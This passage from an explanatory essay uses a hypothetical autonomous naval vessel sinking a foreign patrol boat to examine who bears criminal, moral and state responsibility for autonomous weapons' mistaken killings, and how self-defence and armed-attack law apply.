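Compliance with rules of engagement (ROE) is useful evidence for the defence because it suggests that the accused acted in good faith and took the care their superiors expected. It cannot be a complete defence, since ROE cannot authorise what the law forbids.

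Article 33 also protects only people who had to obey an order, and a rule that permits fire is not an order to fire. The naval commander was ordered to activate the vessel, but nobody ordered an attack on that boat.

The vessel's software applied its firing condition rather than the ROE. If the condition was broader than the rule, the vessel worked as designed and still broke the ROE. The commander could then plead good faith only if unaware of the mismatch. Breaking ROE is not automatically a crime under international law, but a military court can punish it as disobedience.

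### Programmers, testers and manufacturers

The contractor's programmers made some of the most important decisions, such as dropping the radar-emissions test, but they would be hard to convict of a war crime. Gaeta notes that programmers usually work in peacetime, with no link to any particular conflict. Bo argues that they can retain significant control over the weapon through its design, even after someone else activates it, and could be liable if they foresaw the crime. The objection about timing is also weaker if they change the software during the war. If the navy asked the contractor to extend the firing range in the second month of fighting, that update would be clearly connected with the conflict.

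The usual charge against a programmer would be assisting a war crime. The ICC requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A programmer who wants to deliver working software on time lacks this purpose, even if they have read about its errors. Other international courts have accepted knowledge instead of purpose, but the prosecutor must still show that there was a crime to assist. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* reaches a similar result for programmers, designers and manufacturers, who are directly liable only to the extent that they wilfully contributed.

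Identifying the responsible programmer could also be difficult, because different companies may write parts of the software years apart and for other purposes, and a commander may change the settings later.

Gaeta suggests a possible way to hold the official who approved the weapon responsible. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If this duty also bound the individuals who carry out the review, a serious failure could make them criminally liable. One advantage of this approach is that liability would fall on someone who had the test data and enough time to read it. Gaeta presents the idea as a hypothesis that still needs work, and no court is known to have adopted it.

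Victims could also sue the manufacturer, but US law protects military contractors. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that a contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the contractor did not hide a danger it knew about. Contractors are also immune from claims over wartime combat. This combat rule prevented families of the Iran Air 655 victims from suing the US government and also protected the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon.

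These are immunities from civil suits, so they wouldn't stop a criminal prosecution. They would still matter a great deal, because a company is more likely to face a claim for damages than a war-crimes trial. If State A had similar rules, they would probably protect its contractor, because the ministry approved the firing condition and the software followed it exactly. The contractor would lose that protection if it had known that the software mistook curious crews for attackers and had withheld this from the ministry.

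### Discipline and administrative inquiries

Governments can go further than the treaties. According to Bo and colleagues, some countries punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and others treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary or administrative offence.

These lesser routes usually begin with an internal inquiry. Many armed forces routinely assess every strike afterwards. Some also run safety investigations into technical failures, as well as administrative investigations. Administrative investigations establish the facts and may lead to a criminal case. They can also examine faults in the system as a whole and conduct that falls short of a serious violation.

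In the patrol-boat example, investigators could report that the testers never included a fast, silent but harmless boat in their trials, that the ministry had no procedure for reviewing the firing condition when relations changed, and that one officer could not supervise four vessels. State A could then remove the naval commander, reprimand the official and change the watch schedule without proving that anyone intended a crime. It could not discipline the programmers, who work for the contractor, but it could refuse to give the company further work.

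Human Rights Watch objects that penalties short of criminal punishment carry less condemnation, and so do less to deter others or satisfy victims. Secrecy makes this problem worse, as it did after the *Gettysburg* shooting. State B is unlikely to accept an unpublished reprimand as justice for its dead sailors.

### Is there a gap in the law?

Human Rights Watch concludes that fully autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap and that states should therefore ban them. The United States and some other countries hold that existing law is sufficient. According to Spadaro, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends the use of autonomous weapons, considers the gap overstated.

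Part of the disagreement arises because people compare autonomous weapons with different kinds of soldier. Human Rights Watch argues that when a soldier commits a crime, a court can at least convict the soldier. This is true of a soldier who murders civilians, but one who kills them through an honest mistake commits no war crime, and an autonomous weapon's errors are more like honest mistakes. The law already left many mistaken killings unpunished before anyone built such weapons. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes that such gaps are inevitable, whether or not AI caused the mistake, and challenges claims that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people.

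Autonomy makes it more likely that the knowledge needed for recklessness is divided among several people. A soldier who fires recklessly knows both how poor the evidence is and who might be in the way. In State A, the programmers knew how crude the firing condition was but not where the navy would use it. The naval commander knew the waters but may not have known how crude the condition was. Together they knew enough to make the sinking foreseeable, but perhaps none of them knew enough to be reckless. Criminal courts cannot normally combine the knowledge of several people to convict one of them.

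Bo and colleagues therefore recommend that states specify what each person in the chain must do and know. They also expect digital logs to help investigators trace a decision to the person who made it, although opaque software may make this harder. State A could require the naval commander to read the weapon's error rates and sign a statement that they are acceptable for the waters and period of the patrol. If the vessel then fired on a harmless boat, a court would have evidence of what the commander knew. This would not make every mistake a crime, and a commander who had weighed the figures carefully might deserve an acquittal.

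The table applies these rules to the sinking of the patrol boat in peacetime and of the fishing boat in war. It also includes the naval commander's superior, to whom command responsibility could apply.

| Person | Decision | Mental state to prove | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior ministry figure | Approved the rule allowing fire on hostile intent | Peacetime: negligence. War: intent that forces attack civilians, or possibly recklessness outside the ICC | The rule is not unlawful on its face |
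| Contractor's programmers | Wrote the firing condition | Peacetime: negligence. War: knowledge that they were assisting a crime, and at the ICC that purpose | They worked before the war, and perhaps nobody committed a crime for them to assist |
| Ministry official | Approved the weapon for service | Peacetime: negligence. War: knowledge that approval would assist a crime, and at the ICC that purpose | No court is known to have made weapon reviewers personally liable under Article 36 |
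| Naval commander | Set the area and activated the vessel | Peacetime: negligence. War: intent and knowledge at the ICC, recklessness under *Galić* | The commander relied on the ministry's approval and did not know the target |
| Watch officer | Did not stop the shot | Peacetime: negligence. War: at least awareness that the target might be civilian | Twenty seconds, four vessels and unsettled law on omissions |
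| Commander's superior | Left the vessel in service | War: knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime | Perhaps no human subordinate committed one |

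## The moral argument that nobody is responsible, and the replies

A court might acquit everyone who had a part in sinking the patrol boat. Some philosophers think autonomous weapons raise a deeper problem, which is that perhaps nobody is morally responsible either. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. Some of them conclude that armed forces should not use such weapons.

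### The argument in steps

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the manufacturer and operator, who are ordinarily held responsible for what a machine does, cannot fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict how it will behave. He wrote that society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

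Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine. Together, the two papers support this argument:

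1. A person is morally responsible for a killing only if he or she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon lack that control and foresight over its particular killings.
3. The commander who sends it out lacks them too.
4. The weapon itself cannot be morally responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for those killings.
6. An armed force fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
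7. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

On the second premise, Sparrow notes that programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, in which case the buyer becomes responsible. A weapon that learns may also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

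The third premise is harder to defend, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow would treat an autonomous weapon the same way if it were only unpredictable. But he thinks that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, it eventually becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choices. Human approval may not remove the difficulty. A pilot who fires because software has marked an aircraft as hostile relies on a judgement the pilot did not make. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in roughly this position.

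Sparrow defends the fourth premise by arguing that damaging a robot or switching it off would punish it only if it suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person's life at risk.

The sixth premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow holds that a force treats people like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

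### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow argues that a weapon could be independent enough to excuse its commander without being responsible itself, and he gives child soldiers as an existing example. A child with a rifle decides whom to shoot, so the commander does not fully control the killing, but the child does not understand the moral meaning of the act well enough to deserve punishment. He argues that nobody is responsible when such children kill civilians. His argument does not depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

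Sparrow expects future autonomous weapons to fall into the same middle region between tools and responsible adults. He says the weapons that existed in 2007 had not reached that region and were still comparable to artillery. To reach it, a machine would need something like its own aims and beliefs, which it could revise through experience.

State A's vessel applies a fixed firing condition, so by Sparrow's own test it is a tool. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, similarly describes current systems in general as tools that operators wield, though it adds that blaming the user seems least fair when a machine acts unpredictably. If the patrol-boat example has a responsibility gap, the vessel's independence is not the cause.

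### Knowingly taking a risk

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023) surveys the debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and sorts the replies by three questions: whether the responsibility gap exists, whether it is a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close it.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that nearly autonomous weapons create the gap Sparrow describes, and they use his own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and sent them to kill. Simpson and Müller hold that Kony and the adult lieutenants who helped him are plainly responsible, although they did not control each shot, because they armed people who lacked the competence to use weapons properly. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent in the same way and is responsible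 for the crash.

The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) similarly argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for unjust harm if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon's unpredictability could cause it. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

Sparrow could reply that Kony wanted unjust killings and the adult with the car was careless, while a commander may be neither malicious nor careless. If a weapon has passed demanding tests and kills fewer bystanders than soldiers would, sending it out is not obviously negligent. Simpson and Müller accept much of this. They think autonomous weapons can leave a "blameworthiness gap", in which people die wrongly and nobody deserves blame, but they deny that this makes the weapons impermissible.

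They illustrate the gap with the example of a bridge. A public authority sets how reliable the bridge must be, which they call its tolerance level, and an engineer builds it to that level. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls after a once-in-300-years rain, perhaps nobody is responsible, because a stronger bridge would have used money better spent elsewhere.

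Public authorities would set how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only within its approved limits. Anyone who neglected these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

Simpson and Müller require the weapon to put civilians on the other side at less risk than an all-human force would, and to make that risk as low as technology allows. They test whether such a change in risk is fair with an example of 20 million people. Each person begins with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 40.

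| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller object to Policy F. It saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were at the start, for the benefit of others. Policy G shares the benefit unequally but leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble G, because one side's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's civilians would face less.

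This comparison depends on what would have happened without the weapon. In a war, soldiers would probably have fought instead. In peacetime, State A might have sent fewer patrols. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crewed ship wrongly fires on 0.2% of the harmless boats it meets and the uncrewed vessel on 0.1%. If crewed ships would have met 250 harmless boats, the expected number of wrongful shots is 0.5. If uncrewed vessels are so cheap that State A patrols four times as much, they meet 1,000 harmless boats and the expected number rises to 1. State B's sailors are then in more danger, even though the vessel makes half as many mistakes per encounter. State A also fails the requirement to keep the risk as low as possible, because it could have forbidden an uncrewed vessel to fire first.

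### Control over the risk

Armies have long held people responsible for killings carried out by others. Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels. If an autonomous weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and the military and civilian leaders above it can share responsibility for what it does.

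More precisely, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen whenever the commander gave a certain order, and would not happen otherwise. In this sense, State A's naval commander did not control the sinking of that particular patrol boat, because the same order might have led to a week in which the vessel never fired. But the commander did control whether boats in the area were at risk of being sunk, since without the order there would have been no armed vessel. Nobody would excuse a person for throwing bricks off a roof without looking just because they did not choose whom they hit.

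This view makes the commander responsible for creating a risk, but Sparrow's sixth premise concerns responsibility for the deaths. Two commanders who take the same risk are equally responsible on this view, even if only one commander's weapon kills anyone. Unlike the person on the roof, a commander may also have a good reason to send out a patrol. If so, the commander has to explain the decision but may not deserve blame for it.

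Oimann adds that commanders train their soldiers, whereas other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. Blaming the commander may therefore mean blaming someone simply for holding a position in the hierarchy. This objection is weaker in the case of State A's commander, who could have asked to see a fixed firing condition before activating the vessel.

### Tool or agent

Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that Sparrow's middle region does not exist. If a weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for its actions in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights that people violate by making it fight. If it is not an agent, people are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. When nobody could have known, the death is an accident, like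 one from any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard sees no moral difference between software and an office full of workers carrying out a set of decision procedures.

Sparrow can answer that children are neither tools nor fully responsible agents, so some category must exist between the two. But this does not excuse the adults who arm children. Simpson and Müller's reply still stands on that point, and Robillard does not need to show that no such category exists.

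A reader who commented on Robillard's article made the more practical objection that, even if someone is always responsible in principle, the chain from programmer to commander may be so long that nobody can establish who it is. Better records would help, but Oimann points out that tracing causes does not settle who deserves blame. Investigators could learn from a complete log of the sinking that the patrol boat came within 1,500 metres, but they would still have to judge whether a careful engineer would have chosen that distance.

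Some of the disagreement is about responsibility itself. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect it to older disputes over "reactive attitudes", such as resentment towards someone who has done wrong. If resentment is fitting only when a person had control, responsibility depends on who had control. If people become responsible partly because others hold them so, a society could decide to expect more of those who deploy autonomous weapons, though it would still need to show that the new expectation was fair.

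### Blaming the navy as a group

State A's navy may be to blame even if none of its members is. Oimann distinguishes the responsibility gap from the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm and it seems right to hold the group responsible but unfair to hold its members individually responsible. The group is then still a responsible agent. She also notes that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to share out, so a programmer's responsibility does not shrink when a commander is also involved.

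Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be a moral agent. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer, and a navy seems to fail the same test, since only its members can suffer. Cutting its budget would hurt sailors who had nothing to do with the patrol. But a navy can consider reasons, rewrite its orders and apologise through its officers, none of which the vessel can do. These abilities are a good reason to give the navy duties after a mistake, but a weaker reason to punish it.

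Wood (2024), replying to Isaac Taylor's *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, warns against overlooking individuals. He argues that in almost all cases one or more people are "ultimately and obviously" responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and everything that follows from it. This is convincing for the decision to deploy, but Sparrow's argument is about whether they are also responsible for everything that follows, and calling that obvious does not answer him.

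### Whether the gap is new

Another reply is to accept that gaps in responsibility exist but deny that they rule out a weapon. According to Oimann, Patrick Taylor Smith argues that wars between human soldiers routinely produce deaths for which nobody is accountable. One example is deaths caused by soldiers' honest mistakes, which the law often leaves unpunished.

Earlier gaps in responsibility do not justify adding more, and Sparrow already allows for occasional accidents. His argument depends on how often a weapon leaves nobody responsible, and nobody has good figures on this for either soldiers or machines. His reasons for the sixth premise also do not depend on a state of war. The families of State B's sailors have at least as strong a claim to an answer in peacetime, when the sailors had less reason to expect an attack.

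The dispute is still open. In *The Morality of the Use of LAWS* (2025), Oimann, a lecturer at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, described moral responsibility as one of the most debated concerns about these weapons.

### What standing rules change

Standing rules of engagement narrow the responsibility gap because an identifiable person made the rule behind the shot. State A's vessel fired because the patrol boat met written tests based on the senior ministry figure's rule, whereas a learning weapon might fire for reasons that nobody wrote down. State A had decided in advance that its vessels would fire on a boat that behaved this way, even though no one there had heard of this one.

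But the rule did not mention 25 knots, and the programmers who chose that number did not send the vessel into disputed waters. Each person could defend their own part:

- **The senior ministry figure:** Crewed ships had followed the same rule for years without sinking anyone by mistake.
- **The programmers:** They followed the specification and reported that the software could not recognise a merely curious crew.
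- **The ministry official:** The vessel passed every trial in the approved test plan.
- **The naval commander:** The ministry had cleared the vessel for this kind of patrol, and State B's boats had kept their distance for months.
- **The watch officer:** Twenty seconds was too short to check an alert while supervising three other vessels.

If all of this is true, the ministry figure's defence has a weakness. The rule may have been safe on crewed ships only because their officers held fire when in doubt, and the vessel had no such officer on board. The other four each relied on someone else to have dealt with the curious crew. The decisions were unreasonable in combination, even though each may have been reasonable given what the person making it knew.

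Simpson and Müller's division of duties helps to find the fault. An inquiry could start by asking how reliable State A required the vessel to be when it met harmless boats. If the ministry never set a standard, the fault is mainly the ministry's, because the programmers had no standard to meet. If it did set one, the inquiry can check whether the software met it and whether the commander stayed within the approved limits.

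Either way, curious crews with their radios off are an ordinary hazard in disputed waters, unlike a once-in-300-years storm that brings down a bridge. A sensible standard would have covered them, so someone in State A probably deserves blame for the sinking. The best candidate is whoever divided up the work without asking anyone to check that the rule, the firing condition and the patrol area were safe together.

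The answer would be different if State A had set a strict standard, tested silent approaches and reviewed the firing condition every month, and the vessel had fired because a freak radar reflection made a slow boat look fast. Then there might be nobody to blame, even if it was clear who wrote the rule.

### Blame and three other duties

People also mix several meanings of "responsible". It can mean that someone deserves blame, or that someone has a duty to explain what happened, repair the harm or act to prevent it from happening again.

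| Sense of responsibility | What it would involve after the sinking | Does it require a blameworthy person? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Condemning or punishing someone who acted badly | Yes |
| Duty to explain | Telling the families which rule, threshold and order led to the shot, and why State A chose them | No |
| Duty to repair | Apologising, compensating the families and caring for survivors | No |
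| Duty to prevent repetition | Disarming the other vessels until the navy has corrected the firing condition | No |

Standing rules should make the duty to explain easier to meet, since the reasons for the shot are already written down. In practice, State A would probably classify both the rule and the firing condition, so the families might receive no explanation even though everyone in the chain could give one.

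The duty to repair harm can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Simpson and Müller give the example of a company that sells a valuable malaria drug with rare but serious side effects. The company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers them, even if it was right to sell the drug. The United States likewise paid the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air 655 without admitting liability. Oimann describes "blank check" proposals that go further, under which a person agrees beforehand to answer for whatever a military robot does.

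The duty to prevent repetition is the most urgent, because State A's other three vessels run the same software. The navy can disarm them the same night, before anyone knows who was at fault. Robillard considers this kind of examination essential after any wartime harm, and worries that belief in a responsibility gap discourages it. Oimann also reports Daniel Tigard's suggestion that people could sanction a machine by restricting its tasks or rewriting its code. This would be a sensible precaution, but it is hard to see as punishment.

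None of these steps gives the families someone to resent. Oimann cites John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm but nobody is a suitable target. They may then punish the wrong person, such as the watch officer, who is the easiest to find.

Before the patrol, a minister could try to prevent this by publicly accepting responsibility for any boat the vessel wrongly sinks. That promise might meet Sparrow's minimum demand that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill, or that someone can be held responsible for it. It would also give the minister a reason to ask hard questions about the firing condition. But if the minister asked them, received honest answers and made a reasonable decision, punishing the minister would be as unfair as punishing the commander.

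## State responsibility and the legal meaning of the first shot

State B can claim against State A for the sinking without first finding a guilty individual. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles largely match customary law, which binds all states, though they are not themselves a treaty.

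In public, the two governments would probably argue about who fired first. That phrase combines four legal questions:

1. Was the shot an act of State A? If not, State A does not answer for it.
2. Was it an unlawful use of force? If so, State A owes reparation.
3. Was it an armed attack? If so, State B may use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.
4. Did it begin an armed conflict? If so, the wartime rules on targets and prisoners apply to both sides.

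The order of fire does not determine whether a state acted lawfully. A state that is about to come under attack may be acting lawfully if it fires first, while return fire may be unlawful if the danger has passed.

### Whose act the shot was

Article 4 of the commission's text treats the conduct of any state organ, including a navy, as conduct of the state. Article 7 applies this even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it is acting in an official capacity. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers took a French national to a barracks and shot him after failing to extort money from him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means that came with it.

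Spain's government gave a practical reason for this rule in 1898. Without it, a state could excuse almost any abuse, because outsiders can rarely prove whether an agent was following orders. The same problem arises with software, because State B cannot check whether the vessel stayed within its firing condition.

Articles 4 and 7 refer to organs, persons and entities, and an uncrewed vessel is none of these. The usual view is that a weapon is an instrument of the organ that uses it. Firing a shell, for example, is attributable to a state because the navy that fired it is an organ of that state. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* also argues that a state always remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon. Rebecca Crootof reaches the same result in *War Torts* (2016), whether the weapon is compared to ordinary equipment or to a soldier.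 A soldier's acts are also attributable to the state, even when the soldier disobeys.

The division of work might save every individual in State A from conviction, but it does not help State A itself, because the ministry figure, the official, the naval commander and the watch officer are all part of the state. The contractor's programmers are not, but State B does not need to rely on their conduct, since the navy chose to arm a vessel with their software.

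Another reason State A is the easiest party to hold responsible is that State B need not prove what any one person knew. Crootof adds that a state is best placed to control how its weapons are designed and used, and has enough money to compensate the victims.

### Malfunction and hacking

Suppose a fault had made the vessel fire although its firing condition was not met. Article 7 contains no exception for a state's own forces when they escape its control, so State A could not rely on one. The rule is different for private groups acting under a state's direction, because the state is not responsible for any of their conduct that escaped its control.

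State A could instead plead *force majeure*. Article 23 excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. The excuse is not available if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. If a coding error caused the shot, the plea would probably fail because State A helped cause the situation by buying the software and sending the vessel out with it. If its ministry had read a test report giving a 0.1% chance of wrongful fire, State A would also have trouble denying that it had assumed the risk.

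Hacking raises a more serious doubt, because somebody else may have fired. If agents of a third state took over the vessel and sank the patrol boat, the shot was that state's act. State B might still complain that State A had left an armed vessel easy to hijack, but that would be a claim about poor security, where the law's requirements are less clear.

Attribution is harder when a hacker only feeds the vessel a false radar track and the vessel's own software then fires. The better view is that the shot is still attributable to State A, because the vessel responded to its readings as the navy had configured it to, and a sailor whom an enemy tricks into firing is still acting for the navy.

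### Force that nobody meant to misuse

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force in international relations. As the legal scholar Vidmar explains, force is wrongful on its face unless the Security Council has authorised it or the state is acting in self-defence. State A has no authorisation, so it must rely on self-defence.

A state whose autonomous weapon sank another government's patrol boat might first try to describe the incident as policing in its own waters. *Guyana v. Suriname* makes this difficult. In 2000, Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig to leave a disputed area and warned its crew of consequences if it stayed. Nobody fired, but arbitrators ruled in 2007 that this resembled a threat of military action more than law enforcement, and that it was unlawful. Sinking a patrol boat is a much clearer case of military action.

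State A could also say that it never meant to attack an innocent crew. But the law of state responsibility does not generally require fault. According to the commission's commentary, which Mauri quotes in the chapter "Killer Pays" in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention", unless the particular rule requires a mental element. Article 2(4) does not mention intention, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents.

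However, an accident is different from a mistake. In March 2022 India launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India called it an accident and later dismissed three air force officers. No one had decided that a missile should hit Pakistan. State A, by contrast, was mistaken about what the boat was doing, but it intended its vessel to sink any boat that met the firing condition, and the vessel did so.

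### Whether a mistake excuses a state

RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), about the Ukrainian airliner shot down near Tehran, describes three possible rules for mistakes. A state might be excused for any honest mistake, only for one that is both honest and reasonable, or for none. A mistake is reasonable on this account if the state took the precautions needed to prevent it. The article favours strict liability, under which Iran could not escape responsibility by showing that its forces had made an honest error.

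The International Court of Justice (ICJ) came close to this position in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about US attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. It held that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for a "measure of discretion". Under that standard, State A acted lawfully only if the patrol boat really was about to attack.

Tribunals have been more lenient about errors in wartime bombing. Mauri cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which in 2005 declined to hold Ethiopia liable for some regrettable targeting errors in its air raids. He concludes that an honest and reasonable error does not breach the law of armed conflict, because the rules on precautions require only what is feasible. But Article 2(4) does not mention feasible precautions. A state that is already lawfully at war has to choose targets with imperfect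 information, while State A could have chosen not to use force at all.

An intermediate solution would be to treat a reasonable mistake as an excuse, which leaves the act wrongful but softens the consequences. A practical obstacle, according to Vidmar, is that no international court has compulsory jurisdiction to examine excuses case by case. Without such a court, State A would in effect judge its own excuse.

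The law remains unsettled. Bo and colleagues say it is difficult to establish whether an unintended harmful incident breaches the law of armed conflict, and Hernández Páez (2024), in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*, says the wider implications of such mistakes have not been fully mapped. The strict rule seems fairer for reparation, because State B's sailors did nothing to deserve being fired on and making State A pay does not label anyone a criminal. Whether a reasonable mistake should protect State A from a military response is a separate question.

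### A machine's reading of necessity and imminence

Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, though others do not. The classic formula for imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

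An autonomous weapon can work well when there is no moment for deliberation, but it is less suited to the choice of means. State A's vessel sends two radio warnings and then fires if the boat keeps coming. Its software never evaluates turning away as an option, although State A would lose only a few hours of patrolling by retreating. Even if the software had read the boat correctly, State A would have to show that retreat would have failed in order to show that firing was necessary.

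If necessity is strictly objective, what matters is whether the judgment about the boat was accurate, not whether an officer or software made it. The use of software matters more if the law excuses reasonable mistakes, because nobody held a belief about this boat when the vessel fired. State A then faces the same difficulty as its naval commander pleading self-defence.

Mauri recognises this difficulty and would require the system to give its operator an intelligible explanation, so that investigators can distinguish a malfunction from what he calls a "false positive", an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented. This would help to establish what happened, but a record of speed and range does not amount to a belief.

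The closest substitute is the responsible officials' belief, when they armed the vessel, that a boat meeting all four tests would probably be attacking. A court could judge that belief by what the officials knew about the software's errors and the local traffic. The same alert is far less reliable when attackers are rare, so a belief that was reasonable when the vessel was armed may be unreasonable a season later. State A would have to show that someone had kept the belief up to date.

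### Killing to protect a vessel with nobody aboard

The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes an attack on another state's "land, sea or air forces, or marine and air fleets". It does not mention crews, so State A can argue that an attack on its uncrewed vessel would count as an attack on its navy.

The United States has often accepted the loss of uncrewed craft without using force. When a Chinese ship seized a US underwater drone off the Philippines in December 2016, Washington protested and got the drone back within a week. After Iran shot down a large surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike. He said an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a US drone went down in the Black Sea after what Washington described as a collision with a Russian fighter, and the United States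 again only protested.

These episodes are weak evidence of a legal rule. The United States may have held back to avoid a war, and in all three cases it was considering a response after the event, whereas State A's vessel was trying to prevent a loss. But the episodes suggest that governments distinguish between losing equipment and losing people.

Proportionality in self-defence limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. It does not require a death on one side to justify a death on the other, so a state could in principle sink a crewed boat to save an uncrewed one. The case is strongest when losing the vessel would put people in danger, for example because it is protecting a ship. State A's vessel was patrolling alone, and the necessity test is difficult to meet because State A could have moved the vessel or let it be damaged and claimed compensation. If State A was mainly worried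 that State B would capture secret equipment, it could have programmed the vessel to erase its data or sink itself.

### Frontier incidents and the single mine

Not every unlawful use of force is an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ separated the gravest uses of force from lesser ones, and said that an armed attack differs in scale and effects from "a mere frontier incident". The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission applied this distinction in 2005 when it held that local border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even when people die.

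The United States rejects the International Court of Justice's (ICJ) distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force, and holds that any unlawful use of force may justify self-defence. This view makes small attacks easier to deter, but it also makes small clashes more likely to escalate. Under the ICJ's approach, a state that suffers a lesser use of force can demand reparation and take peaceful countermeasures. For example, State B could suspend a fisheries agreement with State A but could not shell State A's ports.

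In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice considered the threshold for an armed attack at sea. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters, and in April 1988 a mine damaged the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms each time, claiming self-defence. The court found that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for the missile or the mine, but it did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel might justify self-defence. Sinking a single patrol boat could therefore be enough, particularly if sailors died.

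Another part of the judgment would help State A. The court noted that whoever fired the missile from more than 100 kilometres away could not have aimed it specifically at the *Sea Isle City*, and had programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also found no proof that Iran had laid certain other mines with the specific intention of harming American ships. State A could similarly argue that nobody had aimed its vessel at this patrol boat when the commander activated it.

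If that argument succeeded, a state could avoid committing an armed attack by knowing less about its targets. The judgment does not require this result. Iran was at war with Iraq at the time, and the missile and mines might have hit ships from many countries, so the court had reason to ask whether anyone had attacked the United States in particular. State A's vessel tracked one boat at close range in waters that only States A and B claim, so there is little doubt about whom it attacked.

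Lack of intent is a stronger argument after a true accident. Pakistan protested over India's missile and demanded a joint investigation, but did not respond with force. It is hard to tell whether this was more because nobody had died or because India said the launch was accidental.

Even if the sinking was an armed attack, State B may use force only if that is necessary to defend itself. A second patrol boat could probably have fired on the vessel while the shooting continued. By the next morning that attack is over, and bombing a naval base in return would look like an unlawful reprisal. State B's best reply would be that three vessels with the same software are still at sea and may fire again. State A could answer by disarming them and letting State B verify this, which would protect State B's sailors and remove its strongest legal argument for using force.

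### Whether the shot began an armed conflict

The threshold for an armed conflict between states is lower than the threshold for an armed attack. Under the ICTY's 1995 formula, an armed conflict exists whenever there is a resort to armed force between states. Taken literally, the formula means that one burst from the vessel's gun would trigger the law of armed conflict.

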